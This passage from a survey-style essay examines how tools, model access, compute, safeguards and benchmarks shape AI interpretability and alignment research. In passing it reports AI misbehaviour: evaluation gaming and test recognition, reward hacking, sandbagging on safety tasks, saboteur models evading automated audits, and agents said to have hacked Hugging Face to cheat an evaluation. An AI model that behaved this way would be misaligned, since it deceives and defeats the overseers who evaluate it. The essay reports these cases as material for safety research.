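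The survey can't show how much each of these causes contributes. The focus on small models matters for alignment because some of the behaviour that worries researchers may be absent from them. *vLLM-Lens* cites a 2026 study by Read and colleagues that found evaluation gaming in a model with about 750 billion parameters, and signs that a trillion-parameter model recognised when it was being tested. They did not find the same phenomenon in smaller models. Researchers whose software restricted them to small models could have studied those models for years without seeing it.

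### Sparse autoencoders: from scarce to free

Sparse autoencoders are the best case for testing whether a ready-made tool draws in more effort than it deserves. An SAE takes a list of activations *x* and represents it with a much longer list of features *f*, nearly all of them zero, from which it builds a reconstruction *x̂*. Training typically minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* · (number of active features)

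where *λ* sets how heavily to penalise each extra feature. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, *x* contains 2,304 numbers, and the smaller public SAEs have about 16,000 features. A single unit in the original model often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each feature will respond to only one, such as a topic or an intention.

SAEs were expensive to train at first, and Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) said in *Gemma Scope* that the cost of a full set was limiting research outside industry. The Google DeepMind team then released a free set covering every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and some layers of the 27-billion one. They had trained each of the smaller SAEs on 4 billion tokens and the largest on 16 billion. Newcomers could download these SAEs instead of training their own, or type a sentence into the website Neuronpedia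 and see which features responded.

The release of Gemma Scope made Gemma 2 a standard model for testing new methods. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), published more than two years later, still tests its method on Gemma 2 2B and compares it with the Gemma Scope SAEs, although its main comparison uses new SAEs whose decoders were trained on only 50 million tokens. Using the older model makes sense because the same comparison on a newer one would require another expensive set of SAEs. As a result, new methods keep getting tested on a small model from 2024.

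### What happened when researchers tested them

In 2025 much of the same DeepMind team asked whether SAEs were useful for anything outside interpretability. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training). They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. They expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar examples, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

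The rival method was a linear probe, one of the simplest detectors, which computes a weighted sum of the raw activations. It was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and one that used about 20 features did well on familiar examples but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

To give SAEs a fair trial, the team trained the Gemma Scope SAEs further on real chat conversations, which their original training had lacked, but this closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. It did worse than the probe trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. The researchers had put a great deal of effort into SAEs and had good reason to want them to work, so their negative result deserves more weight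 than a rival's would.

Other groups reached similar conclusions. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAE detectors did not consistently beat simpler methods, even in difficult conditions. AxBench is a benchmark that tests how well different methods steer a model's output in a chosen direction. According to Orgad and colleagues, it found that prompting and fine-tuning often outperform interpretability methods.

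Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic SAE research and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in it. They turned to other subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive and comparisons between versions of a model. Later that year, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) described a broader change in the team's approach. The team now chooses a concrete task that tracks a real safety goal and begins with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and steering. They give Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, as a good example of this approach. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising a test from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

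*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working in this pragmatic style.

### Channelling or self-correction?

Existing tools seem to have channelled some of this research. Nanda and colleagues write that they spent much of 2024 on SAEs and progressed slowly because they judged their work by the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features. Anyone with an SAE can compute both quantities, since they come directly from the training formula, but they are weak evidence of whether the SAE is useful. A team could improve them for months, as this one did, without learning whether the method would help with a safety problem.

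Researchers were already enthusiastic about SAEs before the free ones were released. An influential Anthropic paper had drawn attention to the method in 2023, and Lieberum and colleagues mention the excitement as background to their release. As with Google's TPU, people built the tool for an idea that was already popular. The release probably spread the work to more people and concentrated it on one family of models, which is a weaker effect than deciding what the field studied.

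The correction was also fairly quick, while a comparable reversal for neural networks took decades. Within about two years of the Anthropic paper, one of the groups most committed to SAEs had published evidence against them and moved on to other work. The public tools helped because the team could adapt existing SAEs for its test instead of training everything again.

But these two reversals ran in opposite directions. The SAE researchers found that a method with good tools was overrated, which required only a comparison with a simpler method. Hooker's stronger claim concerns underrated methods, and a method without tools doesn't get into the comparison. The DeepMind team's new rule makes this omission slightly more likely, since a researcher who starts with the simplest methods will design a new one only after those have failed. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a team that needs results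 soon. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that comparisons with simple baselines select work that beats them, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

The objection has some force for SAEs. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, and harmful prompts are easy to collect and label. An SAE learns its features without labels, so its main promise was that it might reveal something nobody had thought to look for. Smith and colleagues saw a little of this when their SAEs exposed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets, though they thought simpler methods might have found these too. They remain hopeful about using SAEs to investigate unexplained behaviour. That use is much harder to score than a detection task with known answers, so the fairest test of SAEs may have been on the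 kind of problem where they had the least to offer.

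## How does access to models decide which questions can be asked?

Training a sparse autoencoder requires reading a model's activations, so outsiders can't train one on a company's closed models without the company's help. AI agents can write a missing library, but they can't reproduce a closed model. Companies keep models closed for commercial reasons and to prevent misuse, and the questions outsiders can study depend on how much access the companies allow.

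### Six levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several levels of grey-box access between black-box and white-box. It adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how developers built and use a system. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) classifies access by whether researchers can sample a model's output, fine-tune the model, inspect its internals or change them, and by what they know about its training. The table combines the two schemes and gives example questions for each level.

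| Access | A question it permits | A question it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Text output | Does the model mislead users in a given test? | How likely is a harmful answer that appears once in a million runs? |
| Token probabilities | How likely is that rare answer? | Would a little extra training bring out a skill the model normally hides? |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Does extra training bring out the skill? | Does an internal signal appear when the model cheats? |
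| Internal activity | Does such a signal appear? | Would the signal survive training designed to hide it? |
| Full weights | Does the signal survive that training? | Which of the original training examples taught the model to cheat? |
| Training data and checkpoints, without the final model | Which examples encouraged cheating? | How does the finished model behave in a new situation? |

Token probabilities help with rare answers because a language model writes one token at a time. The chance of a particular answer is the product of the chances of its tokens:

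P(answer) = ∏ₜ p(tokenₜ | prompt and earlier tokens)

A researcher who can see a model's output probabilities can directly calculate the chance of an answer that appears once in a million runs. With text alone, they would need about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once.

A higher level of access doesn't always include the lower ones, since a company could let customers fine-tune a model and still hide its token probabilities. Text output can also mislead researchers about what they are testing. Casper and colleagues point out that outsiders can't separate a model from the filters around it, so they may not know whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it.

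Access to a model's internal activity helps researchers study reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal of this behaviour and probes that detect it while the model is running. Goodfire's researchers could not have built these probes from text output.

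Few models come with their training data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from those whose developers also release data and code, such as Pythia and Olmo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Goodfire investigated how preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, had affected Olmo 3. It needed those pairs, checkpoints from during training and the training recipes, all of which Ai2, Olmo's developer, had published. Anyone asking the same question about most other open-weight models would have to guess at the data.

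Black-box research has advantages too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, partly because it gives concrete evidence about the system itself. The same test also works on any model, whatever its internal design. If the question is what a closed model does, studying the text it produces may therefore be more useful than studying the internals of a weaker substitute in detail.

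### Projects that researchers dropped

Bucknall and Trager examined how researchers obtained the models studied in 66 AI safety papers. Of the 37 industry papers, 26 studied only models that the researchers' own organisation had built, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. Five of the 15 papers on evaluation relied only on an application programming interface (API), through which a researcher's software sends prompts to a company's model, but none of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability did.

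These figures overstate the share of research done inside companies, because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited those. The pattern also exists partly because interpretability researchers need to see a model's internals.

Bucknall and Trager's interviews with 12 researchers are better evidence of channelling. Seven, all based mainly in academia, said access could determine whether a project went ahead. One said their laboratory had "settled on other projects to avoid the limitations." Another wanted to study how models respond to fine-tuning but had no practical way to fine-tune them. The largest open-source models were no substitute because they were too expensive and complicated to train.

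The interviews covered only twelve people and took place in 2023. But these researchers described specific projects they had given up, whereas the studies of chips and benchmarks had to infer researchers' choices from the tools or from published papers.

Missing information can also spoil a project that goes ahead. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developers had trained it on human feedback. After publication, the author learned that they had not, which made the explanation irrelevant.

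### What fits on one GPU

Researchers with the full weights still need somewhere to run the model. The memory needed for the weights is

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, an 80-gigabyte GPU holds at most 40 billion parameters, and slightly fewer in practice because the computation also needs memory. Storing each parameter in half a byte raises the limit to 160 billion, but this rounds the values and so slightly changes the model. Ordinary full training takes about 16 bytes per parameter because the software also stores gradients and running averages. The same GPU can therefore fully train a model of only about 5 billion parameters. To save memory, researchers often freeze the model and train a small add-on called an adapter.

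Many academics have access to less than a whole GPU. NCSA's *System Description* lists GPU slices with 16 or 20 gigabytes of memory for users of a computing service at the University of Illinois. That is enough for models of about 8 or 10 billion parameters at two bytes each. A centre that can run a very large model may have no backup machine for it. In 2026, CERIT-SC, a Czech academic computing centre, told users that a hardware failure had taken Kimi K2.6 offline and that it had no other machine big enough to run the model.

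Some questions can't be studied on small models because the models lack the relevant ability. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in larger models. One studied how models keep track of words that stand for other things, as *x* and *y* do in algebra. GPT-4 did this easily, but an open model with 20 billion parameters struggled, and the researcher doubted that it was worth explaining how the model did something it could barely do. Similarly, in alignment research, Read and colleagues found evaluation gaming only in very large models.

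Long agentic work, in which a model pursues a goal over many steps, takes a lot of computing even when the model is small. If a failure occurs in one run out of 1,000, a researcher needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, which is 24,000 hours of running time if each run takes eight hours. Some failures involve many agents at once. In July 2026, according to Goodfire, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. A researcher with one GPU could study a small imitation of this attack, but wouldn't know whether the imitation had the same causes.

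### Sharing large models through NDIF

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service funded by the US National Science Foundation, removes part of this cost. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe what happens when one runs remotely:

1. NNsight converts the code into a graph, a list of operations with the points at which each one reads from or writes to the model.
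2. The researcher's computer sends this graph to NDIF, which already has the model loaded across several GPUs.
3. Each GPU receives the whole graph and applies it to its own part of the model.
4. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save.

The savings come from many people sharing one loaded copy of the model on NDIF. A request may take only a fraction of a second, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. On an ordinary university cluster, each team reserves machines and loads its own copy, which may then sit idle while the team thinks. With NDIF, researchers can also develop an experiment on a small model on their own computer and then run the same code on a large one.

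NDIF's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, features models of up to 405 billion parameters. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, needs 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, which requires eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs. With NDIF, a student can change the model's activations from a laptop, and an AI agent with the student's account could do the same.

NDIF users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one, although anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware. The featured language models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, and the DeepSeek-R1 family, also listed in NDIF's *Get Started*, came out in January 2025. NDIF can't provide access to the internals of Claude, Gemini or the models behind ChatGPT because it doesn't have their weights. It also can't supply training data that a developer never released.

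Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement, called de facto white-box access, that could extend this kind of research to closed models. It lets researchers run any process on a model but not copy its parameters. NDIF already runs outsiders' experiments without sending them the weights, so much of the engineering exists. A company would still have to agree to the arrangement and make sure nobody could reconstruct the weights from the results.

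### How far do open-weight models trail?

If open-weight models were as good as closed ones, outsiders would lose less by studying them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on 3 December 2026. For each open-weight model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

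The gap is larger in some fields. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of cybersecurity skills from the research group Epoch AI, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* estimates 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public test questions or tune their models to them, so Raschka's figure may be too low for unfamiliar tasks. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

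A three-month delay is short compared with how long many studies take. An outsider who wants to know whether a failure appears at a given level of ability can often wait for an open-weight model to reach that level. Waiting can also work for studies of long agentic tasks, since Mozilla estimates that open models can handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours about four months after closed ones. But the outsider may learn about a dangerous failure only after companies have been selling models with that ability for months.

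These estimates also describe the best open-weight models, which most outsiders can't run on their own hardware. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and would need 2.2 terabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, or 28 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. A researcher with one GPU has to use a much smaller model, which trails the frontier by more than 93 or 177 days. For that researcher, computing costs restrict the choice of questions more than the companies' secrecy about their newest models does.

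Models with similar abilities can differ in their safety training. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation of GLM-5.2 by the nonprofit SaferAI. The model was only a few months behind leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks, but it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks. A method that makes such a model refuse more often might do little for a closed model that already refuses most harmful requests, or might make it refuse too much. Findings about a basic mechanism, such as how a model represents a false statement, are more likely to carry over, but outsiders can't check this without access to the closed model.

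### Inside and outside the laboratory

A company can let its own agents study unreleased models, training data, every checkpoint and the records of other agents' work. Agents outside the company can usually study a closed model only through its interface, and an open-weight model only as far as their computing budget allows. But companies don't always use this advantage. For example, Anthropic's published experiments with automated researchers used open-weight models.

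If a company keeps its best model private, outsiders have weaker models to study and, when AI does the research, weaker agents to study them with. *Model access for third-parties* argues that equal access should be a top priority for outside safety researchers, because it would let them direct billions of dollars' worth of AI labour towards useful work.

In November 2026 OpenAI began to give a few outsiders more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants, working in a secure environment at the company. Transluce's staff planned to spend six weeks there, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says they would study how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Researchers with only text output could not answer this question,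 because they would need to see the tests.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give such evaluators the same access as employees. The difference affects which questions evaluators can ask, because an employee can follow an unexpected result into another part of the company, while the pilot's assessors work within an agreed scope.

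### When safeguards exclude a topic

Even researchers with a capable agent, an open-weight model and a suitable GPU may avoid some topics because the agent's safeguards block requests that look dangerous. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, encountered these safeguards when they asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to make another model safer. That model was a version of Gemma 4 12B from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests.

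The agent had one GPU and 12 hours. It repeatedly wrote example conversations, trained a fresh adapter on them and checked the score on 338 questions. Skye and Eam kept another 337 questions for the final test. They took both sets from two existing benchmarks, leaving out biological and medical material to avoid triggering safeguards.

On the final questions, another AI model graded each answer three times. It marked the stripped model's answers as harmful in 470 of 663 gradings, compared with 26 for Google's official version and one for the repaired model. The repaired model also refused harmless requests in 25 of 348 gradings, up from none. This rise of about seven percentage points exceeded the limit of five that Skye and Eam had set.

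This is a strong result for half a day's work, but it does not show whether the repaired model would help someone make a biological weapon. Refusals learned from other subjects may well extend to biology, but the experiment could not test this. Skye and Eam do not report how often the safeguards would have intervened, so they may have left out more than they needed to. A company can switch off its own safeguards for approved research, whereas outsiders who rely on its agents have to ask for an exemption, use a less restricted model or change the test. Skye and Eam changed the test, so making the model safer on biology could not raise their agent's score.

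## How do benchmarks and evaluation harnesses decide what gets worked on?

Skye and Eam left biology out of their test because of safeguards, but researchers also leave things out because they are hard to test with the available software. That software is often an evaluation harness such as Inspect, or Petri, an auditing tool that runs on Inspect.

### How Inspect and Petri work

The UK AI Security Institute developed Inspect with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software. In the *Inspect* documentation, a test, or task, has three parts. The dataset is a table of inputs, each paired with a correct answer or with guidance for grading. The solver gets an answer from the model, either by sending it the input once or by running it as an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer then grades the answer.

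The first example in Inspect's documentation uses SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The researcher writes roughly a dozen lines of code that name the dataset, match its columns to Inspect's, send each question to the model and have a model grade the reply. One command runs the test, and the researcher can test a different model by changing the model's name in that command. Inspect saves each transcript and its score in a log the researcher can read. It also comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, so for many common questions the researcher doesn't have to write a test.

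Inspect also handles tasks other than quiz questions. In another example, an agent searches an isolated computer for hidden text, and the scorer checks whether the agent's answer contains it. This works because the person who set the challenge knows the answer. It is much harder to write a scorer for an agent that might weaken a safety check in a way its designers haven't foreseen.

Petri covers behaviour that has no single correct answer. Its three AI models are the auditor, the target under test and the judge. The researcher provides a seed, which can be a single paragraph of instructions. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* follows a seed in which the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode and tries to get the target to support destructive plans:

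1. The auditor writes an ordinary system prompt and a first message. The user has been awake for two days and wants help planning a drive to Nevada after emptying their savings.
2. The target replies, seeing only what the auditor has given it.
3. The auditor reads the reply and writes the next message. If the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result, and no real code runs.
4. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try a milder request. The auditor remembers the abandoned branch, but the target doesn't.
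5. After at most 30 turns by default, the judge reads the transcript, including the abandoned branches. It gives scores from 1 to 10 for qualities such as sycophancy and cites messages as evidence.

The judge also scores the audit, so researchers can discard conversations in which the auditor never set up a valid scenario. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and later handed it to Meridian Labs. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

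### What stays expensive

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 ready-made seeds and 38 scales for the judge. Running all the seeds typically takes a few hours and costs a noticeable amount in model fees. A researcher with a new worry about how models talk to people can test it by writing a one-paragraph seed. For failures that appear in a short conversation, Petri has removed almost all the work of switching to a new question, and it may have widened what people study, as AlphaFold did in biology.

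Rare failures still take many conversations to find. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has only a 16% chance of appearing in a run of 170. The auditor improves the odds by pushing the target towards failure, but mainly for failures that somebody thought to describe in a seed.

Longer audits also cost more. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* lists the turn limit as one of the two main ways to control costs. The auditor processes the whole conversation at every turn, so if each turn adds the same amount of text, the total processed over *n* turns is proportional to *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Going from 30 turns to 60 therefore nearly quadruples the total, unless Petri condenses the older messages, which loses some detail. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only in agentic work lasting days, far longer than 60 turns would cover. They warn that alignment could then improve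 more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Meridian Labs advises researchers to compare Petri's scores across runs instead of relying on the absolute numbers, because a judge applies one scale fairly consistently but may be stricter on some scales than on others. The scores can indicate that one training method produces a less sycophantic model than another, but not whether either model is safe enough to release.

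Models can often detect when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour less informative. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) responded with measures to make the scenarios more realistic. Version 3 has an add-on that can run the target model with its real system prompt and surrounding software.

Automated audits can also miss serious problems. When Anthropic tested its pre-deployment audit on three saboteur models, the automated auditing agent exposed only one on its own. A human auditor who read some of the transcripts provided the evidence needed to catch the other two. Three models are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the audit depended heavily here on human reading, which is the hardest part to scale.

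### Five kinds of instruction that nobody scored

Software can also narrow an existing test. Chen and colleagues did not want their agents to make models safer by making them worse at everything else, so they rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score in knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. They measured instruction following with IFEval, a benchmark of requests that a program can check.

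Their program covered 20 of IFEval's 25 families of instruction and skipped the other five because checking them required heavy additional software for detecting languages or dividing up text. Of those five, one restricts the language of the response, two concern its paragraph structure, and two concern combinations of whole responses. A method could therefore make a model worse at answering in a requested language without lowering the model's IFEval score. The omission probably changed little, since general damage to instruction-following would also appear in the other 20 families.

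The size of the test mattered more. Chen and colleagues used 200 IFEval prompts and kept all three ability tests small enough to finish within minutes on one GPU, because they had to repeat them for every method. They rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. For a score *p* on 200 prompts, each interval extends about

1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/200)

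in both directions, or 6.4 percentage points if *p* is 0.7. The intervals stop overlapping only when the score has fallen by about twice that, which fits the researchers' own estimate of 11 to 13 points. IFEval scores fell under the best method for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but every one of these methods passed. To detect drops half as large, the researchers would have needed about four times as many prompts.

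Both shortcuts were defensible in a project that scored so many methods. But the agents could give up some instruction-following for a better safety score, and the check would not have prevented this.

### Tasks with a score and tasks that need judgement

Instructions checked by a program are an extreme case of research with a clear score. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a metric improved, such as the rate at which a model cheats. In normal science, they must also judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments can correct their mistakes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or working out how a future AI system might become dangerous, they can evaluate the work only by thinking and arguing. Einstein's theory of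 relativity is not conceptual research in this sense, however he produced it, because others could test it with experiments and mathematics.

Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from crisp, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, to fuzzy, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to explain exactly how. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, as it was when 19th-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether.

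*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the work by purpose. Empirical research means designing and running experiments, conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and direct work means making a particular system more aligned. The table applies all three schemes to the same examples.

| Task | Carlsmith | Bowkis and colleagues | Cotton-Barratt |
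|---|---|---|---|
| Lower one model's sycophancy score | Number go up | Crisp | Direct |
| Run and interpret an experiment on why models deceive | Normal science | Partly fuzzy | Empirical |
| Decide whether all the evidence shows that a model is safe | Conceptual | Fuzzy and hard to supervise | Conceptual |

Alignment has more judgement-based tasks than capability research because its target is harder to observe. A capability researcher can repeatedly change a model's training and check the result on a benchmark that measures something close to what they want. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model would do serious harm after release, but can measure only proxies for this.

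Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the experimental part of alignment because researchers can inspect and alter models freely, their experiments run at computer speed, and many need less computing power than capability experiments. Bowkis and colleagues put more weight on the judgement this work still requires. Even an agent that searches for misbehaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to test for them. Someone must then combine the results, and ten reassuring papers are weak evidence if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. Shared methods can cause this problem, so ten studies that use the same auditing tool may be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

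Cotton-Barratt groups benchmark design with conceptual work because it has no checkable sign of progress, although experimenters often do it. He thinks agents could automate the rest of empirical research first. If so, the labour available for raising scores will grow much faster than the number of good benchmarks, and existing benchmarks will direct a larger share of alignment research than they do now.

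Some problems would then get very little of this labour. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models to justify one, so agents working on them "have nothing to hill-climb against." *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, reports that the most visible benchmarks cluster around risks that are established or were historically easy to study. Several risks critical to deploying a model have only newer or more specialised tests. This looks like channelling, although people may also have built benchmarks first for the risks they considered most important.

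### The case for more scored safety tasks

One response is to turn more safety research into scored tasks. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes a large benchmark of how well AI systems do safety research, with tasks that could include finding hidden flaws in a model, resisting jailbreaks and retraining small models. Because anyone can check the results, researchers could delegate these tasks even to an AI they don't fully trust, and spend their own time on possible threats, new metrics and surprising findings.

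The best argument for the proposal is that AI companies already have benchmarks for agents that speed up AI development, while safety research has only small, specialised ones such as AuditBench and SAEScientist-Bench. If agents improve fastest at whatever their developers can score, capability research will advance faster than safety research partly because it has better tests. That would be a hardware lottery between whole fields, and a large safety benchmark could reduce it.

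A shared benchmark might also expose sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. In the post, frmsaul cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra did this on safety research tasks. An unexpectedly low score would be a useful warning, but a model that recognised the benchmark could score well on it and still sandbag elsewhere.

frmsaul acknowledges that the proposal is limited because some questions are hard to score, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. This may be the most important question for anyone who hopes to use today's models to align much stronger ones. A popular leaderboard would make agents better at the scored tasks, but this question would take as much work to study as before. The benchmark would still help if the researchers it freed moved to the unscored questions. It could make the imbalance worse if they also chose the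 leaderboard tasks, where results would come faster.

### Do safety scores measure safety?

More benchmarks would help only if their scores reflected safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether models got better safety scores simply by becoming more capable. To measure general capability, they took 26 chat models' scores on 12 ability benchmarks and found the weighted combination that varied most between models, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between this measure and each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100% if both put the models in the same order and −100% if the orders are opposite.

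| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

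For comparison, pairs of ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. A company could therefore raise its scores on ETHICS or TruthfulQA by training a larger model and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. More capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy, so a better score there was more likely to reflect work on that problem.

A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability, because a more capable model may really be more truthful. The correlation is also less of a problem for an agent that has to improve one fixed model, since it can't raise the score by switching to a larger one. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score mostly tracks accuracy when researchers compare different models, but it can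 still be informative when they compare methods on a single model.

Later studies found that safety benchmarks often disagree with one another. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that the unambiguous half of BBQ mostly tracked capability, yet BBQ accuracy is still often the only bias result that companies report for recent models.

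Agents that optimise a flawed score could make the flaw worse. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, in which a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a fraction *π* of the records are unsafe, a model that labels everything unsafe has a precision of *π* and a recall of 1, so

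F1 = 2*π*/(1 + *π*)

In R-Judge, *π* is 0.527, so a model that calls every record unsafe gets an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. An agent could raise the score of any of those five by training it to call everything unsafe. Averaging a model's accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe records would remove this loophole, because a model that always gives the same answer would score 0.5.

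Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models on R-Judge and two other agent-safety benchmarks, and as in the benchmark lottery, the ranking depended on the test. Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising safe records on R-Judge. AgentHarm's score gives no separate credit for refusing, so a model that attempts a harmful task and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. The benchmarks test different behaviour, so their disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid, but a team that targets only one ignores the failures that only the others detect.

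Chen and colleagues found that improvements from hill-climbing on a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests. When their agents optimised for three to five benchmarks at once, the models also tended to do better in Petri audits that the agents had not optimised for. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, recommends that designers borrow established methods from safety engineering for modelling and measuring risk.

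Even research that checks whether benchmarks work favours tests that are easy to run. Desai and colleagues excluded tests with more than one turn to save computing. They also excluded tests that need human graders, because they wanted to automate the scoring. Their evidence therefore covers single-turn tests that can be scored automatically, and is of little use for judging the long or judgement-based tests that alignment researchers may need most.

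## Do AI agents prefer familiar tools?

Safeguards, benchmarks and budgets limit what an agent can study, but within those limits it often picks its own programming language, libraries and datasets, and sometimes its own research question. Most of the evidence on how agents choose comes from ordinary programming rather than research. Researchers can set the same programming task hundreds of times and count how often agents pick each tool.

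### Choices made without guidance

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models on 525 Python tasks. The prompt told the models to use an external library but didn't specify which one. Every model used the same three libraries most: NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, which handle numbers, tables and charts. By the researchers' count, the models used NumPy needlessly in up to 45% of cases. It appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it.

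Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A task can have several good solutions, and a prompt that demands an external library encourages models to use libraries they don't need, although other wordings gave similar results. Each model used 32 to 39 libraries, which Twist and colleagues see as a lack of diversity, but the reference solutions used only 34.

The models' choices of programming language are harder to justify. When they wrote the first code for five projects in which Python is a poor choice, such as a low-latency trading platform, they used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. Twist and colleagues also asked the models to rank the best languages or libraries for a project, but the rankings only weakly predicted what they then used.

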